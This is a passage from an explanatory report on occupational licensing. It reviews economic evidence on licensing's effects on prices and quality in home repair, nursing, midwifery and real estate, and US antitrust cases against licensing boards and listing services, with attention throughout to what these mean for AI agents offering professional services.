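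According to the model, customers valued the licensed work more, which offset 80 per cent of the price increase. If a licence raises the price of a $100 job to $115, the job is worth about $12 more to the customer, who ends up $3 worse off. Higher wages make up for only about 60 per cent of what the required training costs workers. Licensing reduces the total value that the occupation creates for workers and customers by about 12 per cent, and workers bear 70 per cent of that loss.

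A higher fee is not all rent, because someone who spent an extra year in training needs part of it to pay for that year. The people who clearly gain are those already in the trade, if a new licensing law lets them skip the training. If AI agents do most of the work, customers may be paying for training that the work no longer requires.

The wage result is more reliable than the employment result. In five checks, the wage effect stayed between about 12 and 17 per cent. When Kleiner and Soltas compared each occupation only with similar ones in the same state, the fall in employment shrank to about 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Their model infers workers' losses from the fall in employment, so their estimate of a 12 per cent loss is less certain than it looks.

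The model also measures the benefit of licensing by what customers will pay, which leaves out harm to strangers. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of a passer-by at a building site. The measure also leaves out harm to an absent owner whose house someone else sells with forged papers.

Kleiner and Soltas say that their main findings are uninformative about doctors and lawyers. But they noticed that a licence adds more to customers' willingness to pay in occupations that more states license. If that trend extends to occupations that every state licenses, a licence would raise willingness to pay there by 50 per cent, enough to make it worth having. This projection goes beyond the data, but it is a good reason not to assume that licensing affects medicine and law as it affects optical shops.

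### Home repairs bought online

More direct evidence on prices comes from a website where customers describe a job, such as painting a room, and professionals bid for it. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analysed over a million requests from across the United States.

One study of a site where customers hire professionals first tested whether customers care about licences. A professional could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge after checking it, typically about six days later. The delay did not depend on how good the professional was, so any jump in hiring when the badge appeared would be due to the badge. There was no detectable jump, whereas a professional's chance of getting hired rose sharply after a first customer review. In a separate survey of about 5,200 people who had recently hired someone for home repairs,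 fewer than 1 per cent mentioned a licence among their top three reasons for their choice.

Customers may ignore badges because they assume the law already keeps out incompetent workers. In the survey, 53 per cent supported licensing and 16 per cent opposed it, though 37 per cent didn't know whether their own job required a licence. The published version, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), adds some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes.

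For the second test, Farronato and colleagues compared strict and lenient states by combining fees, exams, minimum ages and required experience into one strictness score. A painting contractor in Massachusetts, who only has to pay $250, scores about one standard deviation below a pest controller in Oregon, who must pass two exams. A plumber in Rhode Island, who needs five years' experience, scores about one standard deviation above the pest controller. An increase of one standard deviation raised the price customers paid by 3.2 per cent, or about $8 on the average job of $239, but had no detectable effect on the share of five-star reviews or on whether customers used the site again.

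The study by Farronato and colleagues is good evidence that stricter rules don't make customers happier, but much weaker evidence that they don't make anyone safer. A homeowner may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring starts a fire six years later. The researchers acknowledge that they could miss rare, expensive mistakes and harm to people other than the customer. They also left out states with no state-level rule for the occupation, so they measured the effect of making a licence harder to get, not the effect of requiring one.

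Price data also leave out customers who find nobody to do the job. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* covers 21 million observations from another home services marketplace and reports that licensing reduced the rate at which professionals accepted customers' requests by an average of 25 per cent.

Studies of other trades mostly match the home repair results. Farronato and colleagues cite earlier studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants and doctors in which stricter requirements left quality unchanged or made it worse. Teachers are an exception, though the gains went mainly to high-income areas. Of these groups, accountants are probably the closest match for lawyers and financial advisers, since their clients also struggle to judge the work. Robo-advisers' lower fees don't measure the cost of a licence, because their firms work under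 largely the same rules as firms with human advisers.

### Nurse practitioners and doctors

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. They typically complete 500 to 720 hours of clinical training, compared with 10,000 to 16,000 for doctors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that 30 states let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision. These laws may be the closest human precedent for letting AI agents practise medicine, because they allow a cheaper provider to do part of a doctor's job.

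Supervision rules raise prices. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found from insurance claims that tighter rules made a routine check-up for a child 3 to 16 per cent more expensive, with no sign of better or safer care. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less, so doctors have a financial reason to oppose independence, whatever they believe about safety. *The effects of nurse practitioner scope of practice laws* (Wallace, Bhai and Hughes, 2025) estimates that full independence cut the total cost of care for people with diabetes by about 20 per cent in urban areas.

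Several studies also suggest that patients stay healthier. The Cato Institute describes one that used hospital records from 22 states between 2010 and 2019 and found that independence reduced avoidable hospital stays for diabetes and other chronic conditions. Benjamin McMichael reported similar results from data for the same years in a talk transcribed by NCSBN (2026), the national council of state nursing boards. He reported the largest effect among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

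*Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (2026) found that the patients with the most chronic conditions increased their visits to nurse practitioners by 46 per cent over four years and received more diagnoses, but their health scores did not improve. A new diagnosis may take years to affect health, so this doesn't prove that the extra visits were useless.

The best evidence in favour of doctors comes from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which let nurse practitioners work unsupervised from December 2016. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 1.1 million visits. Nurse practitioners got healthier patients, which was the only reason they looked better than doctors in a simple comparison. The study therefore compared patients who arrived at the same department at similar times, when different numbers of nurse practitioners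 happened to be on duty. Patients who arrived when more of them were working were more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to their health.

This comparison reversed the result. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11 per cent longer than doctors did and spent 7 per cent more on their emergency care, and their patients had a 20 per cent higher rate of preventable hospitalisations in the next 30 days. Deaths showed no statistically significant difference. Nurse practitioners earned half as much as doctors, but giving them a quarter of the patients would still have cost the system a net $129 million a year. Giving them only the simplest quarter of cases would have reduced the net cost to about a fifth of that.

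The American Medical Association publicised the emergency results in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, while the Cato Institute's case for independence doesn't mention them. The two sides prefer different research, but the findings can be reconciled. Chan and Chen compared two providers for a patient who was already in an emergency department. A state law also affects people who would otherwise wait for an appointment, and the Cato Institute puts the average wait for primary care at nearly three weeks. Seeing a nurse practitioner today can be worse than seeing a doctor today but better than waiting three weeks for a doctor, and the same may be true of using an AI agent.

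A licence is also a crude guide to individual ability. Chan and Chen estimate that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperforms a randomly chosen doctor up to 38 per cent of the time. Within each profession, replacing a provider at the 25th percentile with one at the 75th would save around $900,000 a year, about three times the average difference between the professions. A regulator that relied on professional titles would therefore miss most of the variation in quality. The better providers within a profession earned hardly any more than their peers and didn't get harder cases.

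### Midwives and maternal deaths

Early midwifery laws give the clearest evidence that a licence can save lives. In 1900, midwives attended roughly half of American births, and most states let anybody do the job. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require a licence. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the different dates of these laws to estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births at the time, so the reduction was roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births.

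The result is unusually convincing because one midwife or doctor was responsible for the whole birth, whereas a patient in a modern hospital depends on many specialists. Anderson and colleagues also checked whether better general hygiene could explain the fall. If it did, deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen when the laws arrived, but they showed no such pattern.

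The laws varied greatly. California required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an exam, while Mississippi judged them on character, cleanliness and intelligence. The training itself probably mattered. Anderson and colleagues cite research on rural Norway between 1887 and 1921, where a 10 per cent increase in trained midwives was associated with a 13 per cent fall in maternal deaths.

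Doctors led the campaign for these laws, and their motives were not purely medical. Many wanted to abolish midwifery and blamed midwives for the infections that caused about half of maternal deaths. But studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infections from other patients. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence. Friedman would have recognised a profession using the law against its competitors. The law still reduced deaths, so a licensing law can be useful even if its supporters had selfish motives.

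The midwifery laws introduced a first standard, while the home repair study compared stricter standards with looser ones. The first basic requirement may provide most of the benefit, while a fifth year of required experience may add very little. Recent midwifery laws fit this idea. Kiser (2024) studied states that began to license midwives who aren't nurses and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Licensing gave mothers in these states more choice of provider.

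### Real estate commissions

Americans have long paid about 6 per cent of a house's price in commission, and a shortage of agents doesn't explain it. *Two-sided platforms and the 6 percent real estate broker commission* (Grochulski and Wang, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond working paper, reports that the number of realtors rose from about 0.7 million in 1995 to 1.5 million in 2019. Yet 96.5 per cent of about 2.6 million Houston listings between 1997 and 2019 offered the buyer's agent exactly 3 per cent. Sellers typically paid their own agent another 3 per cent.

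Hsieh and Moretti (2003), in *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, found that in American cities where houses cost more, real estate agents sold fewer houses per hour worked and their real wages were no higher. High commissions attract more agents, who compete for the same number of sales. Suppose the average house costs $200,000 in one city and $600,000 in another. At 6%, the commission is $12,000 in the first and $36,000 in the second, for much the same work. If the second city ends up with three times as many agents per sale, each sells a third as many houses and earns no more than an agent in the first.

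Agents in expensive cities are more likely to spend much of the extra time looking for clients than giving customers better service. Hsieh and Moretti can't completely rule out better service, but they found that buyers in those cities spent slightly more time searching, not less. If so, customers pay too much without making agents rich, because the excess fee pays for wasted work. Barwick and Pathak (2015), in *The Costs of Free Entry*, simulated the market in Greater Boston and estimated that halving the commission would lead each agent to sell 73 per cent more houses and save consumers about $2 billion.

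With so many people already entering the trade, an easier licence would probably do little to reduce commissions. One reason agents don't compete on price is steering, where buyers' agents avoid houses with lower commissions. On a $400,000 house, a 3 per cent commission pays the buyer's agent $12,000, while 1.5 per cent pays only $6,000. Grochulski and Wang cite Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017) and two more recent papers as evidence that agents steer clients away from low-commission listings. An AI agent that showed its user every suitable house, whatever the commission, would remove the penalty for offering less, but it would need access to all the listings.

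Grochulski and Wang use a model to explain why the commission rate is 6 per cent and not 9. In their model, brokers sign up nearly all buyers by giving them small services for free, so a seller who doesn't use a broker has little hope of finding a buyer and is left with keeping the house and renting it out. If being an absent landlord costs 6 per cent of the house's value, brokers can charge up to 6 per cent before sellers give up on selling. The model predicts higher commissions where rents are low relative to house prices. Data from 77 local markets in 2019 fit this prediction, although expensive cities also differ in many other ways.

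If the model is right, an AI agent that makes brokers more efficient won't reduce commissions, because the brokers will keep the savings. Sellers would benefit only from software that helps them find buyers without going through brokers. Grochulski and Wang propose banning contracts that entitle a buyer's agent to a commission on a house the buyer found outside the brokers' system.

Commissions also give real estate agents little incentive to get the best price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more than comparable homes they sold for clients, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The data covered 98,000 sales in the Chicago suburbs, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes. According to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, the selling agent kept 1.5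 per cent of the price. On a $400,000 house, waiting for 3.7 per cent more would bring in another $14,800, of which the agent would get $222. Agents' homes may be better in ways the data don't show, but the weak incentive remains, and a licensing exam doesn't change it. An AI agent that charges a flat fee has no reason to hurry a sale, unless its developer also earns a commission.

Economists disagree about the effects of the 2024 settlement, under which sellers' agents no longer have to offer commissions to buyers' agents. Gabrovski, Kospentaris and Ortego-Marti (2024), in *Endogenous Realtor Intermediation and Housing Market Liquidity*, predicted 2.5 per cent higher house prices, 17 per cent fewer sales and 23 per cent fewer buyers. Their model assumes that sellers used to advertise prices and fees but now negotiate both privately. Real sellers still advertise asking prices, so the model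 probably overstates the harm. Grochulski and Wang mention a more hopeful model by Kim (2024), in which commissions fall by half if buyers and sellers must each pay their own agent. The settlement doesn't require this, because sellers may still choose to pay the buyer's agent.

### Why AI agents may not follow the human pattern

The price studies probably understate how much customers could save if AI agents were free to compete. Nurse practitioners in the veterans' system cost half as much as doctors, while an AI agent might handle a simple case for a few cents. AI agents also cannot meet a rule that the licence holder must be a natural person, whereas an optician can meet a licensing requirement by training for a year.

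The quality studies are a less reliable guide, because an AI agent can repeat the same error across many customers. Suppose 1,000 clerks each prepare 100 deeds a year and get 1 per cent of them wrong. They produce about 1,000 faulty deeds a year, with many different faults. Now suppose one AI system prepares all 100,000 deeds. It makes no mistakes in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year an update makes it misread a common type of property description, and it gets 20 per cent of the deeds wrong. The long-run error rate is still 1 per cent, but the bad year produces 20,000 faulty deeds.

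A researcher who watched this system for five years would have a 77 per cent chance of seeing no errors, and might conclude that it was much safer than the clerks. State comparisons and customer ratings work best for harm that happens at a steady rate, and could easily miss a rare failure that affects thousands of people at once.

Sorting cases by difficulty may also work less well for AI agents than for nurse practitioners. Emergency departments tend to give nurse practitioners the simpler patients, which reduces the harm from their more limited training. An AI agent may fail on cases that look easy to a human, so the same sorting could give it cases it handles badly.

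Repeated errors are, however, easier to find. In the bad year, someone who carefully checked 20 of the AI system's deeds at random would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty one, compared with 18 per cent for the clerks' deeds. Once someone notices the problem, the developer can correct the software for every future customer, whereas retraining one clerk would not correct the work of the other 999.

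## Antitrust cases: what courts found when gatekeepers were challenged

Price studies show how much gatekeeping costs customers but rarely what the gatekeepers intended. Antitrust cases can, because a lawsuit can force a licensing board or trade association to hand over its letters and complaints. The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Dentists who agreed to drive out a cheaper competitor would normally break this law, but if they act as a state licensing board, a doctrine called state-action immunity may protect them.

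### When a state may restrict competition

The doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a dispute over raisins. A California programme let growers sell only 30 per cent of their crop on the open market, while a state commission controlled the supply and price of the rest. A private cartel that did this would have been illegal, but the Supreme Court upheld the programme, reasoning that Congress had aimed the Sherman Act at private conduct, not at the states. The Court added that a state can't protect private lawbreakers just by declaring their conduct lawful.

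The modern test for state-action immunity from antitrust law comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980). The state must have clearly adopted the restriction as its own policy, and it must actively supervise the private parties who carry it out. California made wine producers file their prices and punished wholesalers who sold to shops for less. It charged one wholesaler, Midcal, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. The policy was clear enough, but the state enforced whatever prices the producers chose without reviewing whether they were reasonable, so the Court denied immunity. The raisin programme had survived because a commission appointed by the governor approved each plan after public hearings.

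Licensing boards usually find it harder to show that the state supervises them than to show that it has a clear policy. The statute that creates a board nearly always bars unlicensed people from doing the work, but it may leave the board to decide what the work includes.

### Lawyers' fees for checking a title

In 1971 a couple named Goldfarb agreed to buy a house in Fairfax County, Virginia. Their lender required title insurance, which depended on a title search that only a Virginia lawyer could legally perform. The first lawyer they asked quoted 1 per cent of the property's value, the minimum in the county bar association's published fee schedule. They wrote to 36 other lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied offered to charge less. At that rate, the search for a $400,000 house would cost $4,000 regardless of how much work it took.

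The county association was voluntary and couldn't punish lawyers for charging less than the fee schedule. But every lawyer in the state had to belong to the Virginia State Bar, which had issued an opinion that a lawyer who habitually did so was presumably guilty of misconduct. The county association also warned its members that it might be improper to publicly criticise lawyers who charged more than the schedule.

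In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court called minimum fees for lawyers a classic illustration of price fixing and rejected the argument that the Sherman Act doesn't apply to learned professions. Although the State Bar was a state agency, it had no immunity because no statute or rule of Virginia's highest court required lawyers to charge minimum fees.

The ruling ended the price agreement, so lawyers could now compete on price, but it left the licence requirement in place and unlicensed searchers still couldn't compete with them. The ban on unlicensed searchers rested on a 1942 opinion in the State Bar's own collection, and nobody had asked the Court to review that opinion. Software that could search a title for $20 would still have been illegal after the Goldfarbs won.

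### Dentists against teeth-whitening kiosks

Practising dentists hold six of the eight seats on the North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners, and the state's other dentists elect them. Hygienists elect the seventh member, and the governor appoints the eighth, who represents consumers.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s and charged substantial fees for it. By 2003 people without dental licences were offering the service for less, some from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, mainly about the low prices, and few of them warned of harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period had earned money from whitening.

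North Carolina's dental statute didn't mention teeth whitening. From 2006, the state's dental board sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, often with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It could instead have proposed a formal rule, which a state commission would have reviewed, or asked a court for an injunction. The board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its own licence holders and suggested to mall operators that they expel whitening kiosks, and the non-dentists left the market.

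The FTC charged the board with unfair competition in 2010. The FTC rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists is a safe cosmetic procedure. It ordered the board to stop sending such letters but left it free to take suspected offenders to court.

In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015, reproduced on FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the FTC. A board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates has antitrust immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not work in the market the board regulates, must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. An official's unused power to intervene is not enough. The dental board had no such supervisor and didn't claim to have one.

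The majority worried that people in the dentists' position may confuse their own interests with the public's without noticing, but it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. This makes the test easier to apply, since a court can count the practitioners on a board without determining what they were thinking.

Justice Alito, dissenting, pointed out that the Court had upheld California's raisin programme even though the state openly designed it to benefit raisin growers. He added that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before the Sherman Act. He asked how many practitioners make up a "controlling number", and whether an orthodontist who never whitens teeth competes with a teeth-whitening kiosk. These are fair questions, and the majority left most of them unanswered. Alito was also right that a board needs people who understand the profession, but the ruling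 lets a state keep dentists on its board if an official without a dental practice reviews their decisions.

### What the states changed

Most states that responded kept the practitioners and added a supervisor. NASBA's *NC Dental Passed Legislation Impacting Boards of Accountancy* (2017), a list compiled for accountancy regulators, shows how much the new laws differ:

| State | Who reviews the board | What the review covers |
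|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Commissioner of Consumer Protection | Proposed final decisions and other adverse actions |
| Georgia | Governor | All new rules, and board actions that someone appeals or the board submits |
| Mississippi | Governor, secretary of state and attorney general | Proposed rules, but not individual discipline |
| Montana | Commissioner of Labor and Industry | Actions that the department identifies as possibly restraining competition |
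| Ohio | Common Sense Initiative Office | Actions that affect prices or exclude competitors, but not discipline of licence holders |

West Virginia chose a weaker remedy, requiring members of its accountancy board to take training in antitrust law and promising to cover their legal costs. North Carolina, where the case began, did even less. According to *Review of North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (Saunders, 2024), a presentation to state legislators, a committee recommended reforms in 2016. One bill passed the state House that year but never got a hearing in the Senate, and two attempts in 2017 also failed.

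Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guardians or Gatekeepers?* reviewed dental boards ten years after the ruling. Practitioners held about 85 per cent of the seats on average. No state had changed its law to reduce their control, and Georgia, Michigan and North Dakota had given them more seats. In eight states the governor must choose members from a list that a dental association supplies. The foundation, which sues governments over regulations like these, says almost all dental boards violate the Court's standards. That overstates the ruling, which allows dentists to control a board but removes the board's antitrust immunity if the state doesn't supervise it.

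### Telemedicine in Texas

Teladoc, a company that connects patients with doctors by phone, was among the first to use the dental ruling. In 2011 the Texas Medical Board told Teladoc that its doctors had to examine patients face to face before prescribing. A state appeals court held in 2014 that the board had in effect rewritten its own rule, which at the time listed a physical examination only as an example of good practice. The board then issued an emergency rule, which another court blocked. It adopted a permanent rule in April 2015, and Teladoc sued within weeks.

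In *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), the board argued that Texas courts and the legislature already supervised it. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas disagreed. Texas courts could decide whether a rule exceeded the board's powers, but not whether it was good policy, and they couldn't amend it. Legislative committees could comment on a proposed rule but not veto it. The legislature also periodically reviewed whether the board should continue to exist, but had last done so in 2005, long before the disputed rules. Nearly every state board faces similar oversight, so the decision suggests that ordinary court review rarely protects a board from an antitrust suit.

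The board appealed. The Justice Department and the FTC called its rules anticompetitive in a brief to the appeals court, The Hospitalist reported, and the board later dropped the appeal. In 2017 the legislature removed the face-to-face requirement, and Teladoc withdrew its suit that November, according to *Teladoc Antitrust Litigation Reaches the End of the Road* (Semko, 2017). No court finally decided whether the rules broke antitrust law.

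Texas had another such dispute in 2020, when its dental board announced that remote dentistry was not allowed. The board based this on its reading of a rule about recording what a dentist feels during an examination. Pacific Legal Foundation sued, and the legislature stopped the board from banning the practice. Lawsuits put pressure on the boards in both disputes, but the legislature settled them.

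The Teladoc case is less encouraging for AI developers than for telemedicine companies, because Teladoc's doctors had licences and the dispute was about how licensed people may treat patients. An AI system that prescribes on its own also has to overcome the licence requirement.

### LegalZoom and the North Carolina bar

LegalZoom sells legal documents, such as wills, that its software fills in from a customer's answers. The North Carolina State Bar cleared the company to operate in 2003 but began fighting it in 2008, according to the ABA Journal. LegalZoom sued in 2011 for the right to sell its documents. In June 2015, four months after the dental ruling, it filed an antitrust suit against the bar and asked for $10.5 million.

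The North Carolina Superior Court case *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar* ended in a consent judgment in October 2015. The bar agreed that LegalZoom's software didn't practise law so long as the company met certain conditions. LegalZoom had to let customers see a document before buying it and tell them it was no substitute for a lawyer. It couldn't disclaim liability or make customers sue in another state. A North Carolina lawyer also had to review every template, including each part that might appear in a finished document. Neither side admitted breaking any law, and the terms would last at most two years while both lobbied for a statute, which the legislature passed in 2016.

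LegalZoom (2015) said that the agreement required no material changes to its business. If so, the bar spent seven years opposing a service that it then accepted almost unchanged. But customers gained enforceable promises, and the one about liability may protect them better than a licence would.

The lawyer's review is cheap because it covers the template, not each customer's document. If a lawyer charges $3,000 to review a template and 10,000 people buy it, the review adds 30 cents per sale. A chatbot that writes a new contract for every customer couldn't comply so easily, because no lawyer can review in advance every clause it might write. Its developer would have to limit it to approved clauses or pay a lawyer to read each contract.

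### Online brokers and the MLS

Brokers write the rules of a multiple listing service (MLS) without any state ordering them to. State-action immunity therefore doesn't normally protect them from antitrust suits, and antitrust law has done more to open MLS databases than to loosen any licensing requirement.

In 2003 the National Association of Realtors (NAR) adopted a policy that let brokers withhold their listings from the virtual office websites that competitors ran for registered customers. Traditional brokers could still print or fax the same listings for clients. The Justice Department sued in 2005, in *United States v. NAR*, arguing that the policy protected traditional brokers from cheaper online ones. NAR settled in 2008 without admitting liability. The settlement required it, for ten years, to let online brokers show their customers any listing that a traditional broker could hand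 over in person.

The settlement required equal treatment among brokers, but a multiple listing service (MLS) could still limit membership to firms that actually act as brokers. An AI developer would therefore have to become a broker to benefit from the change, even if it only wanted to analyse listings.

*Realcomp v. FTC* concerned home sellers who wanted to buy only limited service from a broker. Realcomp, an MLS in south-eastern Michigan, had about 14,000 members, including discount brokers who charged a flat fee and let sellers keep the commission if they found a buyer without an agent. Realcomp accepted these listings but didn't send them to public websites such as Realtor.com and left them out of its members' default searches, so a seller could pay for a listing that few buyers would see.

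Realcomp argued that these sellers were free-riding because they could find a buyer through websites its members supported and avoid paying a buyer's agent. The discount brokers paid dues like other members, which weakened this argument. The FTC ruled against Realcomp in 2009, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision in 2011. This ruling may matter more than the NAR settlement over online brokers for an AI agent that sells its user's house through a flat-fee broker, because the listing must reach buyers as well as enter the database.

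### The commission verdict and the 2024 settlement

NAR's rules also required a seller's broker who used the MLS to offer some commission to the buyer's agent. Home sellers in Missouri sued NAR and several large brokerages, claiming the rule forced them to pay the buyer's agent and kept commissions high. In October 2023 a jury agreed and awarded about $1.8 billion, which antitrust law would have tripled to more than $5 billion.

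Gabrovski and colleagues report that the National Association of Realtors (NAR) announced a settlement on 15 March 2024, under which it would pay $418 million. Since that August, brokers may no longer advertise a commission for the buyer's agent in the multiple listing service (MLS), though a seller can still offer one elsewhere. Agents who use the MLS must also sign a written agreement with a buyer, stating their pay, before they show the buyer a house. A judge approved the settlement in November 2024. Economists' models differ on whether it will lower commissions.

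The new rules may help buyers who use software in place of a human agent. Suppose a seller had promised 3 per cent of a $400,000 price to whoever represented the buyer. A buyer with no agent couldn't count on getting that $12,000, because the seller's broker might keep it. If the seller hasn't promised the money to anyone, the buyer can ask for a lower price. But the settlement didn't give buyers access to the MLS or change any state's definition of a broker.

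### Private listings and databases with one owner

Brokers now disagree about whether every house should be in a shared database. Compass, one of the largest US brokerages, markets some houses through its own agents before it enters them in an MLS. In 2025 Zillow began to refuse listings that a broker had advertised publicly without promptly sharing them. Compass sued that June, accusing Zillow of abusing a monopoly. In February 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the policy while the case went on. Compass had also sued an MLS in the Seattle area that restricts private listings.

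Each company has an interest in its position. Zillow needs listings to attract visitors, and Compass can earn the commission on both sides of a sale if its own agents find the buyer. Private listings are the greater problem for AI agents. If brokers who handle a fifth of a city's sales kept their listings private, an AI agent with complete access to the MLS would still miss one house in five.

A database that belongs to a single company is harder to open through antitrust law than an MLS. An MLS rests on an agreement among competitors, which is mainly what courts are suspicious of under the Sherman Act. A company acting alone generally has no duty to help its competitors, as the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A bank that decides on its own to block outside AI agents is therefore fairly safe from antitrust liability, but several banks that agreed to block them would not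 be.

In 2025 two courts allowed antitrust claims against gatekeepers to proceed, without deciding whether the claims were true. In June the Ninth Circuit revived claims by CREXi, a website for commercial property, that its competitor CoStar used contracts and technical barriers to stop brokers from sharing listings with CREXi. In September a judge in New York let Particle Health, which gathers patients' records for other companies, pursue monopoly claims against Epic, the leading maker of hospital record software. Particle says Epic cut off some of Particle's customers to protect a competing product. Epic has said it was protecting patients' privacy.

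### What antitrust law cannot reach

Fraser notes in *No antitrust immunity for professional licensing boards* that the immunity doctrine leaves state legislatures free under the Sherman Act to restrict competition as they like. A state's highest court has the same freedom when it makes rules for lawyers. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that Arizona's ban on advertising by lawyers was immune because the state's supreme court had adopted and enforced it, but struck the ban down as a violation of free speech.

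*Increasing Public Access to Essential Professional Services*, an essay by the economist Clifford Winston in The Regulatory Review, asserts that state licensing requirements violate federal antitrust law. *Parker* contradicts this for requirements that a legislature wrote. Illinois's ban on AI therapy and California's ban on lawyers delegating their work to AI are both statutes, so a developer would need a constitutional argument or a new law to overturn them.

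The Sherman Act also cannot stop a profession from asking for such laws. In the 1950s, railways paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. Much of the material appeared to come from independent groups. The truckers sued, and in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court ruled for the railways, because people may petition their government even when they want to destroy a competitor. The ruling does not protect shams, such as baseless lawsuits meant only to burden a competitor. Stigler found that railways benefited from truck weight limits in the 1930s, and under *Noerr* antitrust law allows almost all lobbying of the kind he described.

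Even when a gatekeeper loses an antitrust case, the ruling provides little evidence about whether its restriction is worth having. Courts don't estimate how many harmful acts a licence prevents or how much harm those acts would have done, and they sometimes refuse to consider safety at all. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding was illegal, whether or not it saved lives. The society had argued that bidding on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise.

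In the dental case, the FTC examined safety only for whitening, so its findings don't show that unlicensed people could safely do other procedures, such as pulling teeth. The cases also overrepresent bad behaviour, because boards are rarely sued for admitting competitors or for excluding people who are a real danger. They show that some gatekeepers have used safety as a pretext for protecting their income, but not how common this is.

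### Federal action since 2025

In March 2025 the Justice Department set up an Anticompetitive Regulations Task Force to campaign against state and federal rules that restrict competition. It asked the public for examples of such rules, especially in housing, transport, food, healthcare and energy. The department can comment on state bills when a legislator asks, help agencies revise their rules and file briefs in other people's lawsuits, but none of these steps compels a state to change a licensing law.

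The FTC opened a similar inquiry in April 2025, but it dealt with federal regulations, and states write most licensing rules. In December 2025, FTC staff did support the Texas Supreme Court's plan to stop relying on the American Bar Association to decide which law schools' graduates may become lawyers there. The FTC could only offer advice because the court's rules for lawyers are immune from antitrust law.

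These efforts largely continue older ones. According to McGuireWoods' *New Administration Antitrust Push*, the FTC formed a group to work with states on licensing reform in 2017, and the Justice Department reported on anticompetitive rules in 2018. Practitioners still hold most dental board seats, which suggests that advice alone doesn't change much.

The department's AI Litigation Task Force, announced on 9 January 2026, is more confrontational. Its main job is to challenge state laws that regulate AI, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. A ban on AI therapy fits that description much better than a medical licensing statute that never mentions AI. If the task force won every case, it could remove the newest legal limits on AI agents and leave the older, broader ones in place.

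### If a board orders an AI service to stop

Suppose a company charges $500 for an AI agent that negotiates house purchases. Brokers complain to the state's real estate commission, where four of the five members work in the industry, as the Mercatus Center reports is the case in Ohio. The commission writes to the company, accusing it of acting as an unlicensed broker and ordering it to stop. It also writes to the local multiple listing service (MLS), suggesting that it cut off any broker who works with the company.

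Practitioners control the commission, so it needs active supervision to be immune. It would probably meet the requirement of a clear state policy, because the statute reserves paid negotiation to licence holders. The company could reply that the statute doesn't mention software, just as North Carolina's didn't mention teeth whitening. Boards often apply licensing rules to work that nobody had in mind when the law passed. The Institute for Justice's *Gatekeeping Benefits Gatekeepers* calls this "license creep" and cites cosmetology boards that pursued hair braiders and eyebrow threaders. But negotiating a house price is much closer to a broker's traditional work than teeth whitening is to dentistry.

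Whether anyone supervised the order depends on the state. Ohio's review covers actions that exclude competitors, and its exception for discipline applies only to licence holders, so the review office could examine a letter to an unlicensed AI company. If the office studied the reasons and approved the letter, the commission would have a good claim to immunity. Justia's *2018 Mississippi Code* (2018) provides for review of a board's proposed regulations. A letter isn't a regulation, so a Mississippi board might send one without any supervisor seeing it, and would then have no immunity. In either state, the company's ability to appeal to a judge later wouldn't count as supervision.

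Even if the commission lost its immunity, the company would still have to prove that the commission unreasonably restrained competition. Complaints about the $500 price would help the company, as similar complaints helped the FTC against the dentists. The commission would do better with evidence that the agent had exposed customers to a specific danger, for example by waiving house inspections without asking them. The letter to the MLS would be harder to defend, because it was an attempt to cut the company off before any court had ruled the service illegal.

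If the company won, a court could order the commission to withdraw its letters. It might not award damages, because the Supreme Court left open whether board members can owe them, and a judge may hesitate to compensate a company for losing sales that the licensing law prohibited. The commission could then sue under that law and ask a judge to decide whether the agent needs a licence. The state's attorney general could also sue, without the conflict of interest that led the dentists to lose their case.

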